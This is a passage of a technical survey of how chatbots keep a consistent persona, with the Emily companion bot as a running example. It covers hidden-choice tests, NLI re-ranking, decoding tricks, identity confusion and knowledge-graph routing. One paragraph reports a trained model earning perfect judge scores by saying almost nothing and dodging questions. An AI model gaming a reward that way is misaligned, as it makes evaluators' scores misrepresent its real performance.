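No persona covers every question a user might ask, and a generator will usually answer the uncovered ones anyway. Shanahan and colleagues explain what happens using twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Unlike a person, a chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" does not pick one and stick to it. It produces each answer to fit the previous ones, and many objects remain possible until it names one.

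The user can test this by giving up and asking for the object. The chatbot names one that fits all its answers. When the user then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. If it had settled on an object at the start, it would name the same one both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game that lets students see this for themselves.

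Shanahan and colleagues extend the argument to the character a chatbot plays. At any point, many characters fit what the chatbot has said so far, and each answer rules some of them out. Emily's persona is compatible with her having zero, one or two sisters. If these three answers were equally likely, two fresh conversations would agree only a third of the time, and five would all agree once in 81 attempts on average. Raising the model's accuracy on stored facts would not help, because the number of sisters is not stored.

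In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on four open models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Each model either chose a secret word for a game of Hangman or played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about five candidates that fitted the conversation so far, including the one revealed. A model passed if it said yes to the secret it had revealed and no to the rest. Ordinary chat models passed between 2% and 26% of the time.

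Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model cannot reliably keep to an unstated choice that varies between conversations if the conversation is its only record. Suppose that flu and pneumonia both fit everything the simulated patient has said. Some further question must have the answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The conversation reads the same whichever illness the model chose at the start, so the model is equally likely to answer "yes" in either case and cannot reliably be right in both. Hidden reasoning doesn't help if the chat service discards it after each turn, as is usual. The proof doesn't apply to a model that chooses the same illness every time, because it needs no record of its choice. Training may make a well-known chatbot give the same name every time, but it is unlikely to do so for the number of Emily's sisters.

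Models did better when the program updated a private note and put it back into their input at each turn. In the best version, the models passed 76% to 100% of the Hangman tests. Results for the simulated patients ranged from 18% to 96%, so having a note does not guarantee that a model will use it well. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, mostly did little better than no memory, because the secret had never appeared in the conversation.

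Once Emily has told a user that it has two sisters, that fact is in the conversation, and later replies can stay consistent with it. The next user's conversation starts without that fact unless someone has saved it.

### What newer models still get wrong

The contradiction rankings from 2019 and 2020 are now history. Models have grown enormously since then and usually state a supplied fact correctly when someone asks for it, as the low error rates of simulated patients suggest. Recent failures involve more than recall. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2, on characters from sixteen English and Chinese novels. They divide the use of a persona into four steps:

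- Anchoring means following the supplied persona and not the model's existing associations with a name. The test gives Tom Sawyer a different name and checks whether the replies still fit him.
- Selecting means using the part of the persona that suits the moment. The test reverses or removes the relevant details and measures how the reply changes.
- Bounding means staying within what the character could know. The test asks about later events in the plot or things outside the character's world.
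- Enacting means turning all this into a natural reply in character.

A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers adjusted its scores to match those of a human rater. The table gives the averages for three models of increasing size from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each with an ordinary written persona.

| Step | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 7.08 | 8.07 | 8.31 |
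| Selecting | 7.35 | 8.42 | 8.41 |
| Bounding | 7.30 | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Enacting | 5.93 | 7.45 | 7.73 |

The middle model scored higher than the smallest on every step, with the least improvement on bounding. Qwen3-Max, which is far larger, scored only slightly higher than the middle model on anchoring and enacting, and almost the same on selecting and bounding. In another family, GLM, by contrast, the larger model scored 0.20 to 0.29 points higher on all four steps.

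Bounding requires a model to withhold information that the character couldn't have and to give a suitable reply instead, such as admitting uncertainty. The models rarely gave away such information, but they were much worse at finding a suitable reply. With a more structured persona prompt that Wang, You and colleagues designed, GPT-5.2 scored 8.92 in English for avoiding the forbidden answer and 7.47 for the reply it gave instead, which was the best English reply score of the twelve models. A companion chatbot has much the same difficulty when a user asks about a sister its persona doesn't mention.

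The scores come from one run per model, and the adjustment relied on a single rater who had helped write the scoring rules, so small differences in score mean little. The tests also depend more on characters' traits and situations than on their names or ages. Each test covers only one reply, so it can't show whether a character would give the same answer an hour later.

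## How far can training and decoding reduce the contradictions?

Researchers have tried to strengthen a persona's influence on a generator's output by changing the network, its training and the way it picks words. Most of these changes help, but how much depends heavily on the test.

### Speaker embeddings

In an early fix, Li and colleagues learned a speaker embedding, a list of numbers, for each of their Twitter users. Their network already predicted each word of a reply from its current state and the previous word, and they added the speaker's embedding as another input at every word. Whenever the network gave the real next word too low a probability, training adjusted the embedding along with everything else, so nobody had to label the users by age or country.

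To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?" For each pair, they collected answers for 20 speakers from a model with embeddings, and five judges compared these with answers from a model without them. Leaving out ties, the judges found the model with embeddings at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. They found it clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases and clearly less consistent in 1.6%.

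Li and colleagues concede that their gains are "not spectacular". One of their simulated speakers said it came from England, lived in London and was 18, however the questions were worded. Another said it lived in Jakarta but came from England, and gave two different ages and two different subjects of study.

A more basic drawback of embeddings for a chatbot like Emily is that nobody can write a fact such as "Shenzhen" into one. The network learned each embedding from at least 60 of a user's exchanges, so to move Emily to another city, its makers would need conversations in which Emily mentions that city. The later fixes all start from written information about the character.

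### Checking replies with an NLI model

Welleck and colleagues used an NLI model to compare each candidate reply with each sentence of the persona, then moved contradictory candidates down the list. Kim, Kim and Kim added such a model to Blender and repeated the test with 31 candidates. The share of items in which a contradiction ranked first fell from 42.4% to 6.0%.

This test suits the method unusually well. The NLI model was trained on the same collection of labelled sentences that the test came from, and Kim, Kim and Kim note that such models do much worse on conversations for which they have no labels. Every test item also includes 21 candidates that don't contradict the persona. In a real conversation the generator has to write the candidates, and if all of them place Emily in Madrid, re-ranking can't help.

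Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, moved the NLI model into training so that the generator would learn to avoid contradictions. They used reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes a reply, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Their score was:

Reward = 0.4 × naturalness + 0.6 × (highest entailment − highest contradiction)

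Naturalness is the probability that a person wrote the reply, as estimated by a separate network. The NLI model compares the reply with each persona sentence, and the other two terms are its highest probabilities of entailment and contradiction.

Suppose Emily says "I live in Madrid", which scores 0.8 for naturalness, 0.05 for entailment and 0.9 for contradiction. The reward is 0.32 − 0.51, or −0.19. "I live in Shenzhen", with the same naturalness, an entailment score of 0.95 and a contradiction score of 0.02, gets 0.88. "How was your day?" is unrelated to the persona, so its reward of about 0.32 comes almost entirely from naturalness. The formula therefore gives a higher reward for mentioning the persona accurately than for leaving it out.

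The reward is for a whole reply, but the generator picks one word at a time. To estimate how good a word was, the program finishes the reply from that word in five ways and averages the five rewards.

A different NLI model, which was not used in training, then found contradictions in 12.08% of the original generator's replies, 5.56% of the trained generator's and 1.16% of those written by people. This model labels about 89% of test pairs correctly, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages. Song and colleagues also asked five people to judge consistency, but most of the sampled replies were neutral and the results were inconclusive.

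Without the naturalness term, contradictions still fell to 7.19%, but the generator's replies became clumsier and more repetitive. Perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3, and the variety of word pairs fell by more than a third. Even with both terms, only 19% of the generator's replies expressed something in the persona, compared with 48% of people's replies.

### Penalising the wrong words

Ordinary training lowers the probability of a wrong word only indirectly, by raising that of the right one. Unlikelihood training, which Li, Roller and colleagues applied to contradictory dialogue, adds a penalty for particular wrong words:

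Penalty = −log(1 − p(wrong word | context))

If the model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.5 after "I live in", the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.02, the penalty is only 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on wrong words that the model is likely to pick.

A person or program first has to identify the wrong words. The probability taken from "Madrid" may then go to "Shenzhen", but it may also go to "Barcelona", which is just as wrong and was not penalised.

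### An imagined listener

Kim, Kim and Kim changed their generators' decoding and left the training alone. They drew on research suggesting that people who care how others see them behave more consistently. Before each word, their program uses only the generator's own probabilities to calculate how well an imaginary listener could tell from that word which persona was speaking.

The program needs other personas for comparison, so it takes two more from the dataset, called distractors. It then runs the generator with each of the three personas in turn. The probability that the listener would assign to a persona after a given word is:

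Listener(persona | word) = p(word | persona)<sup>β</sup> × prior(persona) ÷ sum of p(word | each persona)<sup>β</sup> × prior(each persona)

Here p is the generator's probability for the word, given the persona, the conversation and the reply so far. The prior is the listener's probability for the persona before the word is added, and it starts at one third for each persona. After each word, the listener's new probabilities become the priors for the next word. The number β controls how much a single word can change these probabilities.

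The program then adjusts the generator's own probabilities:

Adjusted p(word | persona) ∝ Listener(persona | word)<sup>α</sup> × p(word | persona)

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The number α controls how much the listener counts.

Suppose Emily's generator gives the correct city, "Shenzhen", a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one, "Madrid", 0.6. With either distractor in place of Emily's persona, it gives 0.02 and 0.98. If β is 1 and the priors are equal, the listener's probability for Emily is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.02 + 0.02), or 0.91, after "Shenzhen" and 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.98 + 0.98), or 0.23, after "Madrid". If α is 1, the adjusted probabilities are 0.72 for "Shenzhen" and 0.28 for "Madrid". If α is 2, they are 0.91 and 0.09.

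The adjustment reversed the generator's preference because "Shenzhen" was much more probable with Emily's persona than with the others. If both distractors also lived in Shenzhen and produced the same probabilities as Emily's persona, the city would not help the listener distinguish the personas, and "Madrid" would remain more probable. The method favours words that set a persona apart, which are often but not always the true ones.

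The choice of distractors therefore matters. Kim, Kim and Kim built a 16,000-entry memory to find distractors that had worked well in similar conversations. Blender ranked a contradiction first in 30.6% of items with random distractors and in 19.6% with distractors from the memory. The table compares the memory version with NLI re-ranking, again by the percentage of items in which a contradiction ranked first.

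| Model | Unmodified | Imagined listener | NLI re-ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3 | 24.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Blender | 42.4 | 19.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

The listener more than halved Blender's contradictions without any NLI labels. When Blender already used the NLI model, adding the listener made a difference of only 0.3 points, or about two of the 542 test items. With TransferTransfo, adding the listener removed nearly half of the contradictions that remained after the NLI model was applied.

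The method can also use the chatbot's own earlier replies in place of its persona. When it did, Blender ranked a contradiction first in 26.4% of items. On ordinary PersonaChat conversations, however, an NLI-based score for agreement with earlier replies rose only from 0.57 to 0.58.

Human ratings improved less than the ranking test would suggest. Three judges rated each of 250 replies from TransferTransfo as consistent (1), neutral (0) or contradictory (−1), and the average rose from 0.53 to 0.61. Changing four replies in every hundred from contradictory to consistent, or eight from neutral to consistent, would produce the same rise. The judges rated the replies about as engaging as before.

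Too much weight on the listener makes the language less coherent. With a persona that has five cats and works in construction, an α of 8 produced "i build houses for my cats", and an α of 10 produced near-gibberish. Staying in character can also make replies less tactful. When someone mentioned recovering from alcoholism, the unmodified TransferTransfo said it was sorry to hear that, then falsely claimed to be a retired athlete. The adjusted version replied that it was a workaholic, which was at least compatible with its persona of someone who had spent 15 years at the same company.

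### Chatbots that take on the other speaker's identity

A chatbot may also claim to be the person it is talking to. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied this mistake in *Am I Me or You?*. They used BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter generative model, after training it further on role-play conversations set in a fantasy world. In one example, the chatbot was playing a guest talking to a thief, and it said, "I am your thief!" At that point, the model gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23.

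Crowdworkers held about 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked every reply for mistaken identity, contradiction and several other faults. The unmodified chatbot mistook its identity in 6.45% of its replies and at least once in 35.1% of conversations. People playing the same kind of roles made this mistake in 1.34% of their utterances and 5% of conversations.

Part of the problem seemed to be that BlenderBot could take in only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the description of its character soon dropped out of its input. Shuster and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024, enough for the description and the whole conversation. The error rate rose slightly, to 7.35%. The increase may be chance, but the longer input didn't solve the problem.

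Several of their other repairs rely on a classifier that predicts which character is speaking. The best version picked the right character from 427 in 89.3% of cases. Another version can judge a reply while it is still incomplete. In a scene with a sea witch and a mermaid, it was nearly undecided after the words "Hey there". When the next word was "Mermaid!", its confidence that the sea witch was speaking rose to 99.8%.

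The table gives the results as percentages. Some conversations had several mistakes, so the first two columns don't rise and fall in step.

| Version | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with mistaken identity | Replies with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.45 | 35.1 | 8.26 |
| Longer input | 7.35 | 38.4 | 7.48 |
| Re-ranking finished replies | 5.56 | 34.7 | 4.83 |
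| Re-ranking during and after writing | 4.27 | 33.7 | 8.28 |
| Unlikelihood, worst word only | 7.13 | 39.4 | 8.70 |
| Unlikelihood, all wrong words | 10.51 | 43.0 | 11.64 |
| Extra training in naming the speaker | 10.00 | 49.0 | 8.13 |
| Extra attention to the character | 4.82 | 28.4 | 5.32 |
| Extra attention and longer input | 4.00 | 23.8 | 4.13 |
| Extra attention and re-ranking | 2.23 | 14.7 | 5.33 |

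Re-ranking lets the classifier choose among up to ten finished replies, but these are often so alike that the choice changes little. Shuster and colleagues therefore also applied the classifier while the chatbot was writing, at about 5% of word positions, where it re-scored the ten most probable next words. Compared with no re-ranking, this increased the computation per reply by about 20%, while checking every position would have increased it more than elevenfold.

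For unlikelihood training, the classifier picked out the words that made a reply sound like the wrong character. Penalising them didn't reduce the mistakes, and penalising all of them seems to have made things worse. Shuster and colleagues suspect that too many other words lead to the same mistake, as in the "Barcelona" example. The penalties came from a classifier that predicts the speaker's identity, so the result doesn't show that the method fails on ordinary contradictions.

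After extra training in naming the speaker, the model identified the right character 87.4% of the time, but it got its own identity wrong in 10% of its replies. Apparently, a network can encode who is speaking without using that information when it generates a reply.

The most successful single change was to attention, the mechanism by which a network weights different parts of its input as it picks each word. An unmodified network spreads its attention over the character description and the whole conversation, and Shuster and colleagues found that it gave almost none to the characters' names. They added a step in which the network attends only to its own character's description and the two names, so the conversation can't draw attention away from them. Together with re-ranking, this cut mistaken identity from 6.45% to 2.23% of replies.

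That winning version still contradicted itself in 5.33% of its replies, nearly the same rate as the version with extra attention alone. This is probably because the classifier detects only replies that sound like someone else. It would miss a hunter who claims two sisters and later four, since both replies could come from a hunter. Workers found no faults in 36% of this version's conversations, compared with 27% for the unmodified chatbot.

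The 2.23% probably also understates the error rate slightly. It is based on fewer than twenty mistaken replies, and it is the best result among about twenty versions, some of which will have done well partly by luck. Even so, the difference from the unmodified chatbot is too large to put down to chance.

### Rewards for whole conversations

Abdulhai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and to conversations of up to 60 lines. The model plays its character in conversation with another language model, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores how well each reply fits the persona. This "prompt-to-line" score is the reward for that reply. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes high-scoring replies more probable but limits how far each update can change the model. Because the model receives the conversation so far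 at every step, it can learn to keep to its persona late in a conversation as well as at the start.

Their sample conversations show the mistakes that needed correcting. A character from Wisconsin who worked for a brewery said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. A woman from West Virginia repeated, word for word, her partner's line about the parks of Duluth, in Minnesota. This is the same kind of mistake as the guest's claim to be a thief, but made by a newer model.

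PPO raised the score for agreement with the persona by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. It did better than both training the model to imitate example conversations and a method that learns from a fixed set of replies. The percentages are increases in the score, not reductions in errors. If the model started from its earlier score of 0.619 for casual conversation, it would have finished at about 0.98, with roughly 2 inconsistent lines in 100 instead of 38.

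Such a high score calls for some caution because the same measure was used to train and test the model. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings also improved, but the sample was small, at ten conversations. The judge also assesses each line without the rest of the conversation, so it could not check a reply like "Yes, two" for contradictions.

Some of the judge's marks are wrong. In one sample conversation, it marked three of the student's five lines as contradictions, even though all five fit the persona according to its own written explanations. The student scored 0.4 and probably should have scored 1. Across all the student conversations, the judge agreed with human raters 90% of the time, so errors like these must be fairly rare.

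A model can also score well by saying very little. One character, a social work student from Chicago who loves cooking, got a perfect score for five replies that mostly repeated how food brings people together. None of them contradicted her persona, but they contained almost no details that could have. This may help explain why the model from this study avoided most of the questions in the PICon interrogation.

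### Personas with unusual opinions

Training can make a character more consistent by making it more typical. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) consider people who defy expectations, such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal. A language model tends to give such an activist the opinion most climate activists hold.

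The QuirkyMind system represents a persona both as the text of the character's backstory and as a numerical summary of that text's meaning, converted into a form that the language model can process like extra words. The system is then trained on a series of questions with known answers. One training step moves its representation of the persona closer to the right answer and away from the wrong ones, and another trains it to put the right answer into words. The language model's original parameters stay fixed, and a small set of added parameters adapts it to each task.

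Chu and colleagues tested this on real answers to American opinion surveys, with different people in the training and test sets. The table gives the percentage of answers the models predicted correctly with only a prompt and after training over several questions.

| Model | Prompt only | QuirkyMind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 28.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 28.1 | 37.6 |
| Mistral 3 (8B) | 27.4 | 38.9 |

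The gains were uneven. Llama's accuracy on politics rose from 13.8% to 48.4%, but on religion it fell slightly, from 19.2% to 18.5%. The trained version also had more context than the prompt alone provided, which may account for part of the improvement. Most answers were still wrong, though a backstory can't always determine a person's opinion on a specific issue such as coal.

On personal facts, though, ordinary fine-tuning answered 99.9% of multiple-choice questions about PersonaChat characters correctly, compared with 97.6% for QuirkyMind. Chu and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy worthwhile because QuirkyMind's written replies were more varied. For a chatbot that only has to get facts such as its home town right, the simpler method did better. However, choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it unprompted in the middle of a conversation.

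### Why a low error rate is not enough

These methods are most useful for personal details that a chatbot volunteers. It may mention its job or its cats in reply to all sorts of messages, and a generator that follows its persona more closely will get more of those details right. The best methods also make replies more engaging, or at least no duller. These methods do little to prevent contradictions about facts that the persona leaves out.

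Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over a long conversation. With mistaken identity in 2.23% of replies, the chance of 50 replies without a mistake is 0.9777<sup>50</sup>, or about 32%, if the mistakes are independent. Halving the error rate would raise that chance to about 57%. A companion chatbot may send one user 50 replies in an evening.

Better training can keep lowering the contradiction rate, but the softmax function still gives every wrong city some probability. Re-ranking can discard a contradictory reply, but only if the checker detects the contradiction and the generator has also produced a better reply.

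A program could instead forbid a wrong word such as "Madrid" by setting its probability to zero. But Emily may need the word to say that it would love to visit Madrid, or that a user's holiday there sounds wonderful. To forbid the word only where it is wrong, the program would have to detect that the sentence is about where Emily lives and have the right answer, Shenzhen, in which case it could give that answer directly.

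## How does a chatbot route personal questions to a knowledge graph?

A chatbot can only give a stored answer if it detects that someone has asked for it. Programmers wrote rules for this long before neural chatbots existed, and those rules failed in much the same ways as a modern classifier does.

### Rules and properties in ALICE

ALICE is a rule-based chatbot that Richard Wallace started in 1995. It has about 41,000 rules, compared with about 200 for the early chatbot ELIZA, according to Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*. Each rule has a pattern, which the program compares with the user's sentence, and a template for the reply. The rules are in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), which Wallace designed to be simple enough for writers with little programming experience.

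AIML keeps facts about the chatbot separate from facts about the user. *AIML 2.0 Working Draft* (Wallace, 2014) describes "bot properties" such as name, age and location as global constants. The chatbot's author sets them, and conversation doesn't change them. This is a sensible precaution because many of ALICE's users deliberately fed it false information.

A template can put the same property into different sentences. In one example, the chatbot answers a question about its name by choosing at random from six openings, including "I am", "Call me" and "My name is", and then adding the name.

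Recognising the question is harder. Wallace describes a rule that sends questions matching the pattern `WHO IS *` to an outside web service. The asterisk stands for any words. The rule works for "Who is Alan Turing?", but it also matches "Who is your mother?", which is a question about the chatbot. It misses "Do you know who Alan Turing is?", which the service could have answered.

Wallace's remedy is to write more rules. The pattern `WHO IS YOUR MOTHER` takes priority over `WHO IS *` because an exact word outranks the asterisk. Another rule rewrites "Do you know who Alan Turing is?" as "Who is Alan Turing?" ALICE also logged sentences it had no specific reply for, so that its authors could deal with the most common ones first. Adding rules works well for the few questions that everybody asks, but users can always word those questions in other ways.

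### Building a reply around a fact

In *Assigning Personality/Identity to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2017) replaced such patterns with a trained "profile detector". Their sample profile describes a three-year-old boy called Wang Zai who likes cartoons and plays the piano. The detector first estimates the probability that a message calls for a profile fact, which should be close to 1 for "how old are you" and close to 0 for "how old is your father". If the message calls for one, the detector picks the relevant profile entry, such as age. Otherwise, an ordinary generator replies.

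For a profile question, the program starts from the stored value, such as "piano". One network generates the words before it, working backwards, and another generates the words after it. Decoding can't replace "piano" with "violin", because "piano" is in the reply from the start. The surrounding words can still make the answer wrong. When a user asked "Are you a beautiful girl?", a simpler version of the system replied "Are you a boy?"

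Qian and colleagues trained the networks on 9.7 million posts and replies from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Few of the replies contained the chatbot's own profile values, so they used a program to find the word in each reply that was closest in meaning to the profile value. If the profile value was "piano" and someone had written that they were good at the violin, the networks were trained to build a sentence outwards from "violin", since "piano" could replace it.

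Qian and colleagues tested consistency by asking three questions about the same profile entry in each of 240 sessions. They counted a session as consistent only if all three replies agreed with the profile, and as varied only if all three had different wording.

| System | Consistent sessions | Varied sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Detector, replying with the stored value alone | 58.3% | 2.1% |
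| Detector, building a sentence around the value | 60.8% | 33.3% |

The second system answered profile questions with only a stored value, such as "Boy", so it could not introduce errors by writing a sentence around it. Nearly all of its inconsistent sessions must therefore have come from the detector, which either sent a profile question to the generator or picked the wrong profile entry. On messages that people wrote for the test, the detector correctly decided whether to use the profile 82.0% of the time and picked the right entry 70.5% of the time. Both figures were a few points higher on Weibo posts, the kind of text it was trained on.

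### Emily's three components

Emily has a similar division of labour, but the generator plays no part in answering personal questions. Wang and colleagues built it from three components:

- A classifier labels each message as persona-related or general. It is a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 150,000 messages of each kind.
- A generator replies to general messages. It is a version of DialoGPT, a conversational model with 762 million parameters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on exchanges from Twitter and a dataset of empathetic conversations, keeping only those in which the user's mood improved.
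- A KGQA module answers persona-related questions from the graph.

Suppose a user writes "How shall I address you?" RoBERTa converts the message into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to score each label. If the scores are 4 for persona-related and 0 for general, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The message therefore goes to the KGQA module, which scores the nodes in the graph as possible answers and returns the highest-scoring one, "Emily". Wang and colleagues list eight other ways of asking for the name, including "May I make bold to ask your name?", and Emily gives the same answer to all of them.

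The user then writes "I failed my driving test again." This time the general label gets the higher probability, and the message goes to DialoGPT. A scoring method called maximum mutual information helps filter out empty replies by favouring those that make the user's message easier to guess. "I don't know" would score badly because it could follow almost anything, while a reply about retaking the test would score better. The fact table does not influence the reply.

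### Eight facts among 187,116

The table near the start omits two of the eight entries in Emily's persona, nationality ("World") and gender ("Privacy"). The KGQA module treats "Privacy" and "Forever Young" as nodes, just like "Shenzhen", so when a user asks for Emily's birthday, it returns a stored refusal. This makes the refusal as repeatable as her name, but it also can't change to suit the person asking. A worried parent who asks "How old are you?" still gets "Forever Young", which is charming in casual conversation but a poor answer for them.

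The rest of the graph describes celebrities, using data from a biography website. Only about one in 23,000 of the graph's triples is about Emily, and those triples use 23 relations. The celebrity data lets Emily answer questions about famous people, and is probably why the chatbot has an entry for "Famous as".

The celebrities in the graph also provide training data. Wang and colleagues wrote about ten question templates for each relation, such as "Tell me NE's age", where NE stands for a name. Eight facts would produce only about 80 questions, too few to train on. But a program can fill the templates with the names of thousands of celebrities and take each correct answer from the corresponding triple. The module can then learn how people ask about age in general and apply that to questions about Emily.

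Ten templates still cover only a small part of the ways people ask. Wang and colleagues added more wordings through back-translation, using a program to translate questions into another language and back. "Tell me Emily's age" might become "Say how old Emily is". They made sure that names did not change, since a changed name would make the stored answer wrong. The finished set had 143,776 questions for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing.

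The KGQA module learned from these questions, and the classifier learned from a separate set of 300,000 messages. A personal question gets the right answer only if both components can handle its wording. The classifier also has to send questions about celebrities to the graph, so its persona-related label presumably covers them. It would have to accept a question about a film star's age but reject "How old is my brother?"

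### When personal questions are rare

Emily's classifier labelled 99.5% of its test messages correctly, which is about 100 mistakes in 20,000. But half of the test messages were persona-related, a much larger share than in real conversations.

Suppose that 2% of users' messages are personal questions, that all other messages belong with the generator, and that the classifier gets 0.5% of each kind wrong. Out of 1,000 messages, 20 are personal questions and 980 are not:

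- Personal questions sent to the graph: 20 × 0.995 = 19.9
- Other messages sent to the graph: 980 × 0.005 = 4.9

About 25 messages reach the graph, and about 5 of them don't belong there. The classifier is right 99.5% of the time, yet a fifth of the messages it sends to the graph are mistakes. This share depends heavily on how common personal questions are:

| Personal questions among all messages | Share of messages sent to the graph by mistake |
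|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 19.8% |
| 0.5% | 50.0% |

The percentages in the right-hand column are shares of the messages that reach the graph, not of the whole conversation.

The 2% assumption is a guess, but it has some support. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified chatbot prompts from Twitter and found that 2.0% asked about the chatbot's system and 2.2% about its thinking. Neither group matches personal questions exactly, and a companion chatbot with a name and a home town probably gets more of them. Qian and colleagues note that users ask for personal information particularly at the start of a conversation, so a smaller share of the classifier's graph lookups would be mistaken in the first few minutes than later.

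Wang and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, and the two error rates may also differ. A classifier that missed 0.9% of personal questions and misrouted only 0.1% of other messages would still be 99.5% accurate on a balanced test, but fewer than 5% of the messages reaching the graph would be mistakes. If the two rates were reversed, about 31% would be mistakes.

The results also depend on how difficult the test messages were. Half of the messages that people wrote to test Qian and colleagues' detector were near misses, such as "how old is your sister?" If 2% of messages were personal questions, the detector's 18% error rate would mean that about 176 of the 193 messages sent to the profile were mistakes. Ordinary chat contains few such near misses, so the actual number of mistakes would be far lower. Emily's classifier may have had an easier test. Wang and colleagues don't say how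 many of its general messages resembled personal questions, and it is easy to tell "What's your name?" from a remark about the weather.

### The cost of each mistake

If the classifier mistakes a general message for a personal question, the knowledge graph gives an irrelevant answer. For example, when a user writes "I don't know who I am any more", the reply could be "Emily". The KGQA module ranks the nodes it has, and Wang and colleagues describe no way for it to send a message back to the generator. A one-word reply like this could be hurtful from a chatbot designed to comfort people, but it is obviously wrong, so the user can try again.

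A personal question that reaches the generator instead of the graph gets a fluent answer that may be false. Emily's generator was trained on conversations between many people, and Wang and colleagues don't describe giving it the persona. If a user asks where Emily lives, the generator may well produce "Madrid", and the user has no reason to doubt this until a later question reaches the graph, which returns "Shenzhen".

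If 2% of messages were personal questions and the classifier had the same error rate on personal and general messages, then in every 10,000 messages it would miss one personal question and wrongly send 49 general messages to the graph. Emily's developers could change this balance by raising the probability required to send a message to the graph above 0.5. At 0.9, fewer general messages would get an irrelevant fact in reply, but more personal questions would go to the generator. A higher threshold does less harm if the generator also has the persona, because it will often answer a missed question correctly.

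### The same question in other words

Looking up a fact involves no random choice of words, so once the module has found the right node, the same question should always produce the same answer. A classifier that always picks the more probable label also gives the same result for identical wording. But users rarely repeat a question word for word, and the classifier can label a rephrased question differently. It may send "Where do you live?" to the graph and "Whereabouts are you based?" to the generator.

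If a user asks for a fact in five ways and the classifier recognises each question with a probability of 0.995, all five questions reach the knowledge graph 97.5% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, all five reach it only 59% of the time, which is also how often a generator that names the right city nine times in ten would answer all five correctly. Routing therefore moves some of the inconsistency from the generator to the classifier, and it helps only if the classifier is more reliable than the generator.

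These figures are correct only if the classifier's mistakes are independent. In practice, it will probably recognise the common wordings every time and repeatedly miss a few unusual ones. Most users would then never see a contradiction, but someone who asks "What do they call you?" might see one every time. Follow-up questions such as "And you?" are even harder to classify, because the words alone don't show what the user is asking about.

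Routing also applies only to messages that ask for a fact. If a user mentions a holiday in Madrid, the message correctly goes to the generator, which may produce a reply claiming that the chatbot lives there. Emily does not check the generator's replies against the graph.

### Letting a language model choose the source

More recent systems often replace the two-way classifier with a language model that chooses among several sources. *Large Language Models as Source Planner for Personalized Knowledge-grounded Dialogues* (2023) describes SAFARI, a system that can use no stored text, the persona alone, or the persona and then a collection of documents. For example, a persona may include "I live in Shenzhen" but not the province. To answer "Which province are you from?", SAFARI would first retrieve the city and then a document stating that Shenzhen is in Guangdong.

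SAFARI chose sources least reliably in the rarer cases. About three-quarters of the replies in its dataset needed both sources. The better of two fine-tuned models, ChatGLM-6B, recognised these cases with an F1 score of 87 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with how often it is right when it picks that option.) It scored 47 for recognising that a message needed no stored text and 32 for recognising that it needed the persona alone. ChatGPT, given instructions but no training examples, scored 75, 11 and 21 on the same three tasks. A companion chatbot would have the opposite mix of cases, because most messages to it need no stored fact.

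The next table shows how the choice of source affected the replies. The fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B generated every reply, and an NLI model scored their consistency with the persona.

| How the system chose its sources | Persona consistency |
|---|---|
| Always the persona and documents | 71.6 |
| Always the persona | 72.9 |
| The model chose | 77.0 |
| Correct choice supplied | 86.2 |
| Correct choice and correct text supplied | 90.6 |

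Letting the model choose what to retrieve worked better than always retrieving everything, but its wrong choices lowered the score by more than its right ones raised it. Supplying the correct choice added 9.2 points, and then supplying the correct text as well added another 4.4. Even with both, some replies failed the consistency check because a generator wrote them.

*Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses a simpler version of the same idea. Before replying, the model either selects the most suitable persona sentence or outputs "No persona data needed". A second prompt then highlights the chosen sentence. A wrong choice matters less than in Emily because the model can still write a reply that makes little use of that sentence.

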